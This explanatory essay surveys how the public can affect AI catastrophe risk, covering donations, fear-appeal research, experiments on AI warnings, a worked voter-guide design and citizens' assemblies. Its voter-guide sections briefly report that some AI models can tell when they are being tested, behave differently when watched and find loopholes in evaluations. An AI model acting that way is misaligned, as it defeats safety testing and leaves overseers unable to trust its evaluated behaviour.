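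Less senior employees can't pause a training run by themselves, but their signatures show that people who build these systems are worried about them, which a nurse's signature would not. Speaking out may still have felt risky, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers chose to be anonymous.

Even the executives who signed wanted governments to make it possible for everyone to slow down together, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

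### Volunteering

Volunteering lets people contribute without giving up their jobs. *How can average people contribute to AI safety*, a forum post, suggests discussing AI risk with friends, summarising research, or testing models for dangerous abilities. The last two suit people with some technical knowledge and a lot of free time.

Volunteers can help more by offering a skill that an organisation would otherwise have to pay for. An accountant who does a small charity's books one Saturday a month saves it the cost of hiring one, but would probably add little by commenting on research papers. Volunteers also need training and supervision, so someone who stays for two weeks may take up more staff time than they save. Someone without a scarce skill who can earn $50 an hour in overtime might help more by working two extra hours and donating the $100.

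People can also do harm without meaning to. A commenter on the post warned that developing model tests, funding work that encourages a race, or spreading fear about harmless uses of AI could backfire. The post's author replied that if cautious people did nothing, people less concerned about the risks would make the decisions. That is a reason to choose a project carefully, but it doesn't show that any of the suggested projects helps.

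### What $100 buys

Some groups publish figures that give a rough idea of what a small donation pays for. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS offers each fellow a $5,000 stipend and $8,000 of computing power a month. Pivotal values its stipend, travel, accommodation and meals at £7,500 to £9,500 per fellow. The forum post estimates that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI, though spending has probably grown since.

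| Where the money goes | Total | What $100 amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A MATS fellow | $13,000 a month | About 80 minutes of working time |
| A Pivotal fellow | £7,500–9,500 | About 1% of one fellow's costs |
| All work on existential risk from AI | About $100 million a year | A millionth of a year's spending |
| Public First's support for Alex Bores | About $15 million | 1 part in 150,000 |

The fellowship figures are too favourable because they leave out staff salaries, and the MATS figure also leaves out housing, meals and travel. The figures measure what the money buys, not how much it reduces the risk. A fellow might discover something important, or might go on to help make models more powerful.

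A donation can be replaceable too. If a large foundation would have covered a group's costs anyway, a small donor mainly saves the foundation money, which it may spend on something better or worse. Todd thinks donations are still useful. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, told him it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would help it compete with AI companies' salaries, though it might still struggle to find the right people.

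Donors can compare AI safety with another cause by working out how effective AI safety work would have to be to save more lives per dollar. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets, save a life for very roughly $5,000. At that rate, $100 million saves 20,000 lives. Suppose that AI safety work costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 300 million people. If an extra dollar does as much good as the average dollar, donating to AI safety saves more lives than donating to malaria net charities only if a year's work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 15,000. Many people worried about AI would guess that it does, and many sceptics would disagree. Nobody has measured this effect, whereas researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials.

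Legal limits on the size of political donations rarely affect someone giving $100. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an American could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and general election counted separately, and up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee. Super PACs can accept unlimited amounts. Foreign citizens generally can't donate to American campaigns unless they are permanent residents. Charities that receive tax-deductible donations may do some lobbying but can't support or oppose candidates.

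### "Acutely aware of AI but powerless"

The forum post quotes a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, set in the late 2020s, in which "most people are acutely aware of AI but powerless." He predicted that only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military would have any influence.

The post calls this too pessimistic, because an average person can do a lot of good even if leading researchers do far more, and many small contributions add up. But it was written for regular readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and it describes the average member of the public as having little awareness of advanced AI and little ability to affect it. Its reply therefore does little to show that a bus driver has influence.

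Todd thinks anyone can help by donating, explaining the issue to others or building political support for a pause. He also said that everyone seems to be talking about AI, but very few have taken in what is happening. The midterm polls are consistent with this, since very few voters rank AI as their top issue.

People outside the companies can't stop a training run, as Hobbhahn says. But the employees' statement is evidence that outsiders matter too, because the employees asked for help from a government that American voters can replace.

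## Whether warnings lead people to act

Campaigners, politicians and AI company employees warn the public about catastrophe partly to get people to press their governments to act. But people who hear such a warning might instead worry for a day, decide it is exaggerated, or avoid the subject from then on. Psychologists have studied these reactions since the 1950s, mostly using warnings about smoking, cancer and other dangers people can do something about.

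### Threats and remedies

One of the main theories in this research is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes a person's reaction to a frightening message in steps:

1. The person judges the threat, asking how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message and never consider the remedy.
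2. If the threat seems serious, the person becomes afraid and considers the action that the message recommends. They judge whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy).
3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the person tries to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Witte called this danger control.
4. If the answer to either question is no, the person tries to reduce the fear instead, which Witte called fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions* lists avoidance, playing down the threat and rejecting the message as typical examples.

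A warning about tetanus can include the address of a clinic that gives the vaccine, but a warning that AI may kill everyone can't offer people a comparable way to protect themselves. A bus driver who hears it could write to a senator but may doubt that the letter would make anyone safer. According to Witte's theory, the driver will then stop reading about AI or conclude that the experts are exaggerating, and a more frightening warning will strengthen this reaction.

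### Does a warning without a remedy backfire?

Researchers have tested this prediction with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, people who saw the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended (d = 0.29). A randomly chosen person from this group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

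Tannenbaum and colleagues found evidence that frightening messages work less well when they offer no reassurance about the remedy. The evidence did not support the stronger prediction that such messages make people less likely to do what they recommend, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Messages also had more effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit such as exercise.

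Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of reassurance helps. They combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and sorted the messages by their content:

| What the message said about the remedy | Comparisons | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| That it works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
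| That it may not work | 17 | 0.23 |

Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy, for example by mentioning that people can catch HIV while using a condom, had a small positive effect on average. Telling people they could carry out the action made no difference. The average effect was 0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without it, although only one of the 84 papers tested it separately from reassurance that the remedy works.

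Messages that differ in what they say about the remedy may differ in other ways too. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore also looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that deliberately varied the reassurance. Among people who saw a highly frightening message, those who also read that the remedy works, with or without encouragement that they could manage it, scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups. Some of the gap may arise because some comparison groups read that the remedy was poor.

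In their 2013 meta-analysis, *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok were less optimistic about frightening people. They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did, and just six qualified. That is a small number, but what people do is better evidence than what they intend to do. In those six, a stronger threat led to more action only when people also had a remedy they could believe in. Tannenbaum and colleagues agree that a good remedy helps, but they consider warnings without one merely weaker, whereas Peters and colleagues consider them useless and possibly harmful.

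These results may not apply to AI catastrophe, because the participants usually had a remedy even when the message didn't mention one. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting is possible. About 80% of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín collected were about health, and about half used people aged 18 to 22. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are probably the closest to AI. With an effect that small, a person who saw the frightening message would score higher than one who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

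### The gap between hearing about radon and testing for it

Radon meets nearly all the requirements of Witte's theory, since it can kill, tests are cheap, and repairs work. *Factors Associated with Residential Radon Testing Intentions Among Kentucky Homeowners* (Rinker, 2009) summarises surveys from 1994 to 2007 in which between 52% and 82% of people had heard of radon, but only 8% to 15% had tested for it or considered doing so. These figures may have changed since then. Some of those who hadn't tested had good reasons, since a test is worth less to people who have never smoked or who live where radon is rare. Renters may also have left the decision to their landlords.

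Many other people never reach a decision. Weinstein and Sandman (1992), in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process*, divide the path to action into stages. A person may be unaware of a hazard, aware of it but not engaged, undecided, decided against acting, planning to act, or acting. Some precautions also have to be kept up afterwards. Publicity can move people through the early stages fairly quickly. In 1986, half of the New Jersey homeowners surveyed had never thought about testing for radon, and by 1988–89 the figure for roughly the same region was 14%. But about a year after the second survey, the researchers called back 453 people who hadn't tested, and only 11.5% had since completed or started a test.

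Weinstein and Sandman also report two experiments that counted orders for test kits. In one, 647 people in a high-risk part of New Jersey received a phone call, a letter and a form for ordering a $23 test. For a randomly chosen half, the call and letter warned that their own home had a substantial risk of high radon. For the other half, the call and letter only thanked them for taking part in a survey and promised general information. Overall, 15% ordered a test, and the personal warning made no difference to the order rate.

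In the other experiment, homeowners in two high-risk communities received brochures that differed in what they said about the local risk, how serious high radon levels are and how hard they are to fix. Of the 271 people who returned a questionnaire about the brochure, 19.2% ordered a test, and the version they had read made no difference. This result fits poorly with the theory, which implies that telling frightened homeowners how easily they can fix a problem should lead more of them to act. Rinker also cites studies in which people's beliefs about how well repairs work did not affect their decision to test. People who knew others who had tested were more likely to decide to test, perhaps because knowing them made testing seem normal or because worried people tend to have worried neighbours.

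A more recent experiment in Ireland had more encouraging results, but it measured only what people said they would do. *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (Timmons and Lunn, 2022) gave 1,700 adults a quiz about the gas and showed half of them the correct answers. Those who saw the answers were slightly more worried (3.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale) and thought high radon would harm their household more (5.3 against 5.1). They were no more likely to think their own home had a problem, and no more willing to test it.

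Participants then looked up their area on one of 17 maps, assigned at random. Maps that gave the risk as a number, such as 1 in 5 homes, made people more worried and more willing to test than maps that simply called an area high-risk. Of the people who saw the best design, 54.3% were highly willing to test, compared with 31.5% of those who saw the map Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency was using at the time. Only about 100 people saw each map, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The two groups did not differ reliably in whether they would pay the usual €40 for a test.

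Many of the 54% who said they would test after seeing a better map probably meant it but never ordered the kit. Timmons and Lunn mention that very few Irish households have taken up tests, even when the agency offered them free, so it would be an extraordinary success if 54% did test.

### Climate change and political action

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than radon is, because one person's actions barely affect it and governments can do much more. A citizen deciding whether to write to a legislator about climate change has to believe several things, three of which Hart and Feldman (2016) distinguish in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*: that the citizen is able to take part in politics, that the government listens to people like them, and that the policy would work. Someone who doubts even one of these has little reason to write.

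Hart and Feldman randomly divided 1,426 Americans into seven groups of about 200. One group read nothing. The others read an invented news story about heat waves, floods and other effects of climate change, with a headline and a paragraph that either encouraged or discouraged one of the three beliefs. Participants then rated how likely they were to contact officials, protest, sign a petition, volunteer or donate over the next year. The average answer was 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

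Only two of the six stories reliably changed the belief they were about. The story saying that many people are able to take political action raised readers' confidence in their own ability from 4.51 to 4.87. The story saying that the government was ignoring the public lowered readers' belief that it listens from 3.35 to 3.02. Telling people that a policy would work did not reliably convince them.

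People who scored one point higher on any of the three beliefs scored 0.28 to 0.37 points higher on intended action. But the stories changed beliefs so little that each reliable effect they had on intended action through a belief was only about a tenth of a point.

The discouraging stories did not clearly reduce readers' intention to act. When the researchers held the three beliefs constant, readers of these stories intended 0.20 to 0.26 points more action than people who read nothing, although only one of the differences was statistically reliable. For the story about an unresponsive government, this increase was about twice as large as the decrease caused by weakening readers' belief that the government listens. Perhaps the description of floods and heat waves motivated readers while the rest of the story discouraged them.

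Surveys also show that people who worry about a problem and believe it can be remedied are more likely to report acting on it. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change*, analysed interviews with 44,387 people in 23 countries, most of them European. People who worried more about climate change reported saving more energy at home, but the correlation was only 0.23. It was stronger among people who thought that using less energy, alone or with many others, would help reduce climate change. Respondents gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 10 to the chance that climate change would lessen if large numbers of people used less energy, but only 4.05 to the chance that they would. Someone with those beliefs might think a mass campaign worthwhile but not join because they doubt enough others would. These are correlations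 between people's own reports, so they don't show that making somebody more worried or more hopeful would change what they do.

A few climate studies have recorded what people actually did. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, after the release of the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. For two months, purchases rose by 50% within ten miles of a place showing the film, relative to areas further away. Almost all of an offset's benefit goes to people other than the buyer, so a warning can apparently lead some people to pay to help others. But there was little evidence that the new buyers renewed their offsets a year later.

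Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most. The researchers also offered to have trees planted if participants completed a tedious task. None of the messages led people to do more of the task, and several led them to do less. A frightening message may therefore spread widely without leading people to do anything else about the risk.

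### Warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings measured concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised concern about that risk without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Concern would probably not have risen if most readers had dealt with their fear by dismissing the warning. But concern can rise without leading to action, as it did for many people who learned about radon.

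In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

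This method ranks the messages but does not measure whether any of them leads to action. A person who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages would give the same answers as a person who never signs anything, if both liked the messages in the same order. The ranking could therefore be the same whether every message persuaded many people to act or none persuaded anyone.

The researchers' focus groups give reason to doubt that the most popular theme, jobs, would lead to political action. Participants cared a great deal about the issue but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is a protective action against unemployment, but it does nothing about catastrophe. The scores may also depend on the wording of a few messages. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental-health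 theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only superficial measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Their aims may explain why they treat a message's appeal as evidence that it would mobilise people, but don't make the ranking wrong.

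They explain the low score for existential risk partly by terror management theory, which says that reminders of death make people defensive. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which covers other hazards, tested three predictions from the theory and supported none of them. Of its 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. People may instead find unemployment easier to imagine than extinction, or think it more likely.

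A longer, more detailed argument can change some people's estimates of the risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the two surveys.

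On average, these 89 people raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from 50.5% to 56.9%, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. Most of them (61%) did not change their answer, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

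The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. The study had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. Both surveys took place at the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

Kestin and Soares did not measure behaviour either, and a rise of six points might not affect it. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% and has done nothing is unlikely to act because their estimate rises to 57%. They may be unsure what to do, or doubt that anything they do would help.

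Some people who hear these warnings do act, as the messages sent through ControlAI's website show. But the number of messages leaves out everyone who heard the warning and did nothing, and some senders may have been worried already. A better test would randomly assign people to different warnings, give them all the same form for writing to a legislator, and count how many in each group send it. Weinstein and Sandman ran a similar experiment more than thirty years ago, using orders for radon tests.

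## Designing a decision-focused message about AI catastrophe

There is no known mental-models study of AI catastrophe built around a citizen's decision. In Issues in Science and Technology, Morgan and Fischhoff list past applications of the method, from ionising radiation to trauma triage, but none concerns an AI hazard. To do such a study, researchers would have to adapt the method's five steps to a civic decision. An invented election shows how they might do this.

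Two candidates, Hall and Moreno, are running for an open seat in the US House of Representatives. Hall wants a law that makes companies test their most powerful AI models before release and lets the government block a model that fails. Moreno would leave testing to the companies. The message is for a bus driver who hasn't decided between them and also cares about rent and health care.

Both positions have serious defenders. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if AI companies engage them and set the limits they judge by. On the other side, Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the Trump administration wants "minimally burdensome" federal rules and warns that a patchwork of state laws threatens innovation and national security. At a Hoover Institution symposium in December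 2025, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte argued for regulating AI sector by sector instead of through one central authority.

### The influence diagram

Researchers studying radon know what decision a homeowner faces before they meet one, but in an election they have to ask voters what they are deciding, because many people in the district won't think the race has anything to do with AI. The driver can vote for Hall, vote for Moreno or not vote, and also cares about everything else a member of Congress can affect. The team also needs different specialists, because an AI researcher may know what a test can detect but not whether one more vote in the House would help pass the law.

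The main chain of the influence diagram has six parts:

the driver's vote → who wins → whether the law passes → what the tests find → what the company does → the chance of catastrophe

Each part also depends on other factors. Thousands of other voters help decide who wins, and the Senate and the president help decide whether the law passes. Test results depend partly on whether a model can detect that it is being tested. A company is more likely to hold back a dangerous model if the penalties are large. Developers in other countries, whom the law may not reach, also affect the chance of catastrophe.

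The law could also have effects outside this chain, such as delaying a useful medical system or costing small firms so much that a few large ones end up in control. The second effect links back to catastrophe, because concentration of power is one route to it. Researchers should mark the arrows that specialists dispute, including those whose direction is in doubt.

### Choosing the facts

The diagram contains far more than a voter needs. Researchers can find the facts that matter by putting rough values on the arrows and seeing which changes in those values would reverse the voter's choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

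Suppose the driver prefers Moreno on all other issues combined, by 3 points on a scale of the driver's own. On the same scale, a testing law would be worth 1,000 points if the tests caught dangerous models. If they didn't, it would cost 200 points, because it would delay products and give false reassurance. The driver thinks the tests have a 50% chance of working and that a win for Hall would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The testing issue then favours Hall by 1% × (0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 200), or 4 points, which puts Hall ahead by 1 point overall. Here is how new information would change that:

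| What the driver learns | Better candidate | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Hall | 1 point |
| Hall's win would help the law half as much | Moreno | 1 point |
| The tests have a 30% chance of working | Moreno | 1.4 points |
| A law that fails would cost 500 points | Moreno | 0.5 points |
| The danger is half as large | Moreno | 1.5 points |
| The danger is twice as large | Hall | 6 points |
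| One vote is ten times less likely to decide the race | Hall | 1 point |

The chance that one vote decides the race affects only whether voting, or reading about the candidates, is worth the driver's time, not which candidate is better. Learning that the danger is larger doesn't change this driver's choice, but it could change the choice of someone who initially leans toward Moreno. A message for both of them should therefore give the range of expert opinion.

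This leaves four facts to explain: how much the seat matters to the law, how well tests work, what testing would cost, and how much experts disagree about the danger. The message can leave out how engineers train a model and which executives signed which statements. *Accentuate the Relevant* recommends focusing on critical facts that people don't know or misunderstand, so a fact that nearly everyone in the district already knows needs only a few words.

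### Interviewing voters

Interviews show what people already know. Researchers who use the method often do 20 to 30 of them, then run a survey to find out how common each belief is. In this district they should include people who think AI catastrophe is absurd and people who dislike regulation of any kind. They could ask:

- What will you be thinking about when you choose between Hall and Moreno?
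- What do you think each of them would do about AI?
- What do you imagine happens when somebody tests an AI model?
- If a test went badly, what would the company do next?
- Could AI cause a disaster? How would that happen, and what could stop it?
- What could you learn that would make you switch candidates?
- How much difference does your own vote make?

The first question leaves out AI because mentioning it could make people give it more weight. The question about testing might reveal that some people think the government already approves AI models as it approves medicines, which would make Hall's law look pointless to them. Others may picture a crash test, but an AI model, unlike a car, can behave differently when it is being watched.

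When researchers compare the interviews with the diagram, they can correct someone who thinks one member of Congress could order a company to stop, but they shouldn't correct someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero or at 50%, because some specialists hold those views. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) recommends that messages explicitly state the limits of current knowledge and any disagreement among experts.

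The specialists may have missed something too. If several people fear that officials would use the tests to control what chatbots say about politics, researchers should add that possible effect to the diagram.

### A draft message

A first draft might read:

> Hall would make companies test their most powerful AI models before release and let the government block any that fail. Moreno would leave testing to the companies. Experts disagree about the danger. In 2026, one panel's middle estimate was a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI advances, that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. Some experts put the chance near zero, and others put it far higher. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before release, but they can also miss it, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Testing also takes time and money, which could delay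 useful products and burden small companies. The winner will have one of 435 votes in the House, and a testing law would also need the Senate and, in most cases, the president. Your vote is very unlikely to decide the race, though the chance is higher if the race is close. If you think the danger is serious and tests would help, that is a reason to choose Hall. If you think the danger is remote, or that tests would do more harm than good, that is a reason to choose Moreno. You may also care more about other issues.

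The statement about models recognising tests comes from AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adds that some models find loopholes in evaluations. The draft uses percentages because clear numbers avoid the confusion that words like "likely" and "rare" can cause, as Fischhoff explains in Fleck's interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020). He also calls sending out an untested message "a kind of public health malpractice", since a basic think-aloud test costs almost nothing.

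Researchers should also test a message about an election by asking readers which candidate they think the writer supports. If most of Hall's supporters and most of Moreno's name the same candidate, the draft isn't neutral enough. Half the copies should put Moreno first in case the order matters.

Choosing who should send the message is also harder than it is for radon. The EPA can tell people to fix a radon problem, but a government agency that told them how to vote would be abusing its position. A charity could publish the comparison, but US tax rules require its voter guides to be nonpartisan, and a guide that covers only one issue may not qualify. The comparison would therefore fit best in a guide that also covers subjects such as rent and health care.

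### Measuring success

Researchers should first measure whether readers understand the four facts. A quiz that lets people express doubt, like the one Bostrom and colleagues used for radon, would distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. Researchers could also ask readers what would happen to the testing law if Hall won but the Senate opposed it.

Researchers should also check whether readers' choices fit their own values. A week before showing people the message, they could ask them how much they care about catastrophe, new medicines and other issues, and whether they expect tests to work. They could then work out which candidate best fits each person's answers. If 60% of people who saw no message choose that candidate, compared with 72% of those who read it, the message has helped, even if Hall gets the same share of the vote in both groups. This measure is imperfect because some people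 adopt the views of a candidate they already like. Others may read the message and change their minds about testing for good reasons, so researchers should ask about beliefs again afterwards.

Finally, readers should have a realistic idea of what one vote does. In a district with 300,000 voters, one vote has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the race if every result between 48% and 52% is equally likely, and a chance of one in many millions if the seat is safe. It is therefore a mistake to think either that a vote for Hall will prevent a catastrophe or that votes never matter.

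A rise in concern wouldn't show that the message had worked. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if companies develop AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The audience also became more confident in its estimates. But a driver whose estimate rose in the same way would still not know what Hall's law does or whether tests work. The new estimate would also be further from the 5% median in the large survey of AI researchers. A good message might lower concern in a reader who begins by thinking that extinction is certain.

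### A warning about AI health advice

A warning can change people's attitudes without making them more confident about what to do. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found this in an experiment on warnings about using chatbots for health information, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They drew on the mental-models method for the ideas that a warning should fit the situation in which people will use it and help them understand how the risk arises.

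An experiment randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and two read about risks specific to health. In each pair, one group also read why the risks arise, for instance that a model generates text from probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace. Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

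People who read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the usual line (d = −0.45). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining the mechanism may have lowered it slightly further, but this could easily be due to chance.

The cards did not reliably change people's confidence about deciding when to use a chatbot, although the researchers had expected them to increase it. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them. Neither the health context nor the explanations raised confidence. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

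The warning's effect varied by person and by task. Reading the cards was associated with higher confidence among participants who did better on a two-question quiz about AI, and with lower confidence among those who dislike analytical thinking. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a condition such as arthritis, but not for companionship.

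These results don't show whether anyone made better decisions, because Zhou and colleagues measured confidence with a single question and did not check whether people relied on chatbots when they should. In the group that saw no cards, the people who knew least about AI were the most confident, so a drop in their confidence might be an improvement. So researchers testing the message about Hall and Moreno should not rely on asking voters how sure they feel.

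It is also easier to help people with a warning they see while using a product than with a warning about catastrophe. Someone with a question about a medicine has a decision to make at that moment and can ring a pharmacist instead of trusting the chatbot. They get most of the benefit of choosing well, and may later find out whether the answer was right. The bus driver may have to wait weeks to vote and shares the decision with the rest of the district. If no catastrophe happens, the driver won't know whether Hall's law prevented one. Telling the driver only that AI is dangerous will probably help even less than the cards helped people with health questions.

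### Objections to the design

Choosing which decision to present influences the reader. Even a balanced comparison of Hall and Moreno implies to the driver that AI testing is worth voting on. People who think catastrophe is absurd may object that the message makes it look like a serious possibility before giving any facts. The choice of facts matters too, since a paragraph about China could help Moreno and one about recent accidents could help Hall.

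Researchers can reduce this influence by letting voters choose the issues for the guide and by asking supporters of both candidates to check the text. The National Research Council suggests discussing with representatives of the audience whether a message is needed and how to write it. It judged success by whether people had the information for a better decision, so it declined to recommend ways of getting them to act as the sender wants. These steps don't make a message completely neutral, but explaining the danger without mentioning a decision also draws attention to the danger, and makes the writer's choices harder to notice.

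Listing actions can also overstate their effect. If a leaflet tells readers to vote, write to a legislator and cancel a subscription, they may assume that each action noticeably reduces the risk. Fischhoff advises governments to avoid long to-do lists with no organising rationale. A leaflet could instead cover one decision, state the likely size of its effect, and say so if nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad. Some readers will then reasonably decide that the action isn't worth their time.

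Many readers also have nothing to decide, because they live in a safe district or would choose the same candidate whatever they learned about AI. The guide could say so in its first line, and its publishers could concentrate on close races in which the candidates differ on AI. This would make the guide more useful, but most people would never see it. Someone in a safe district who is worried about AI might still want to know what else they can do, and would need a different message.

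### Explaining AI without a decision

Writers could instead explain how an AI catastrophe might happen and let people use the knowledge however they like. People can want to understand a danger without planning to act on it, and what they learn may help with a decision nobody can foresee. For example, an explanation of why tests can fail would be useful in several elections, while the comparison of Hall and Moreno is useful in only one.

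The disadvantage of a general explanation is that the writer has no clear rule for what to leave out. A full account would include computer chips, biology, military strategy and much else, and most readers would give up. Understanding also may not lead to better choices. In the health experiment, explaining the mechanism did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. In the simulated economy that Sewell and colleagues studied, a causal explanation did improve decisions, but participants made those decisions repeatedly and could see the results. General explanations are therefore more suitable for people still learning what their options are than for people about to vote.

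### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives its members something to decide. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations or answer a poll. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes one version, the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample, provide balanced reading, arrange small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, and then repeat the poll. Participants often learn a measurable amount, and their average opinions can change substantially.

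In November 2025, a citizens' panel in French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend, and the organisers selected 40 by a lottery weighted to make the panel resemble the population. The members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and an independent body to audit ethical practices.

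Catastrophe was not among the five main issues the members chose, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did ask for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. There was no comparison group, so the change might have come from talking with strangers or from the choice of speakers, rather than from anything the members learned about AI.

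The panel also shows how hard it is to avoid steering participants. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the panel, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. One of the panel's proposals asks the government for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The members might well have made the same proposal under a different organiser, since 57% of people surveyed trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

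Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger deliberation the same month with 503 people in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if users kept control, for example by approving an action before the agent completed it. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project, so the results reached people who design such agents, though the companies did not have to follow them.

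A month earlier the lab had run *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which makes it easier to tell what the deliberation changed. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs and housing, not advanced AI.

Some governments have begun to use similar methods. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2026) describes an online platform where any Californian can comment on AI policy. A pilot after the Los Angeles fires led to 19 recommendations. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* reports that a smaller representative group was due to discuss AI's economic and social effects later in 2026.

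None of these panels focused on catastrophe, but Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of the most advanced AI. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. Similarly, a company or country might agree to slow down if it were sure its rivals would too. Landemore and Tang think this requires inspections and a witness that every side trusts. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

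Such an assembly could give its members far more influence than a voter has, if governments listened to it. Carolyn Lukensmeyer, who founded a group that organised large public meetings, warns that representativeness and accountability are hard to achieve and questions whether panels can scale up to national politics. Panels also leave out almost everyone else. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 of more than two million people took part.

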